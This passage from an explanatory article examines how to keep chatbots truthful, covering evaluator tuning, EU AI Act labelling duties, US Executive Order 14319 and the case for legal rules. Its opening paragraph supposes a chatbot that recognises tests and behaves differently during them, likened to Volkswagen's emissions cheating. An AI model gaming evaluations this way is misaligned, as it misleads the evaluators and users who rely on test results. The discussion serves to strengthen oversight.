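Using several evaluators is a better defence against tuning. If a developer obtains one evaluator's questions, its chatbot might score 98% on that test and 80% on two other private tests, and the gap would reveal the tuning. This defence fails if the chatbot can recognise tests in general. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Chatbot evaluators should likewise use questions that real people ask, through the apps people use.

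### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that text does not need a label if a person has reviewed it and a publisher takes editorial responsibility for it.

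AI systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video must also mark their output in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Code of Practice is voluntary, but once the European Commission and the EU's AI Board approve it, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

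None of these duties requires an answer to be true. A label shows the reader that AI wrote something, which is little help when she is comparing two chatbots. Readers who doubt everything with a label will reject many true claims. Machine-readable marks may be more useful, because a search system could use them to avoid treating ten AI-written pages as ten independent sources. Propagandists will try to remove the marks, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote something.

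The United States has used government purchasing to set standards for language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the models federal agencies buy. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

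The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't oblige a company to sell the public an equally truthful chatbot. A company could comply by using a separate set of instructions for federal customers. But if it finds a single version cheaper to maintain, the government's requirements could also affect the chatbot the public uses.

### Whether governments should regulate truthfulness

The case for legal rules is that companies have too little reason to be truthful when customers can't detect errors or prefer answers that agree with them. Companies can also stop voluntary testing when it becomes inconvenient. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Axios that companies' current transparency depends on their goodwill, and that this isn't enough. A law can bind companies that would rather not compete on honesty and protect people who never read test results.

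One risk of such a law is that whoever enforces it gets to decide what is true. Trump's order, for example, calls for neutrality but also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a different president could name something else. Companies that depend on federal contracts might then avoid true statements that the government of the day dislikes, even if no official orders them to. Finnveden thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI could be good if courts judged cases reasonably and set a high threshold, but very bad if it became a tool for political agendas.

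*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* adds that governments may write rules to suit what software can enforce. Software can easily search for phrases common in misinformation, but it may block accurate reports of a vaccine's side effects and miss falsehoods written in sober language. The paper instead favors having journalists, scientists and other human intermediaries challenge one another in public. This protects against a single mistaken authority, but people must still choose which of the challengers to trust.

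Some rules would improve honesty without an official list of truths. Finnveden suggests banning payments to make somebody else's AI system more favourable to the payer, and banning AI systems from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. A court could enforce the first ban by examining contracts, and the second by comparing a system's answers without deciding which was right. The second ban would need careful wording, because a chatbot should be free to tell a patient with kidney trouble to avoid a painkiller that it recommends to others.
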